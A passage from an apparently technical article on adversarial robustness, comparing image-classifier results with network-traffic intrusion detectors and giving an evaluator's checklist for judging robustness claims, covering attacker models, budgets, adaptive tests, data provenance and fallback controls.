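Better architectures and adversarial training have together made image classifiers much more robust to attack. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which cuts an ordinary network's accuracy from nearly 100% to almost zero. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% with further scaling.

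These gains may not carry over to traffic. They relied partly on huge numbers of generated training images, while a generator of malicious traffic would have to produce attacks that still work. Zaro's unhardened CNN scored higher under attack than the best image classifiers, but the scores aren't comparable because the CNN had an easier task and faced a different attacker.

### An acceptance checklist

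An evaluator shouldn't accept one combined score in place of detailed results. Alatawi, for example, proposes a Robustness Index that combines two classification measures with attack success. The best defence scored 0.98, but it had trained on the same eight attacks used in the test.

| Item | Ask for | Retest or reject if |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker | The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to real traffic | The attacker didn't know about part of the defence |
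| Tested budgets | Results at several budgets, in seconds, bytes and packets, including some above the training budget | The report gives only one ε on scaled features |
| Recall under attack | Recall for each attack type at a fixed false positive rate, on later traffic, with unseen attack families reported separately | The report gives only accuracy or an average |
| Adaptive test | Attacks on the complete system, with their settings, including one that needs no gradients | Ordinary attacks do more damage than the adaptive ones |
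| Data provenance | The source and labelling rule for every training flow, and backdoor tests against a clean model | Nobody can trace the data or retrain without a suspect source |
| Fallback controls | Measures that limit the damage when the detector misses an attack, and an earlier model to restore | The detector is the only protection |

Fallback controls can be simple. For example, a web server that closes any request left unfinished after 30 seconds limits the slow DoS attack even if the detector misses it.
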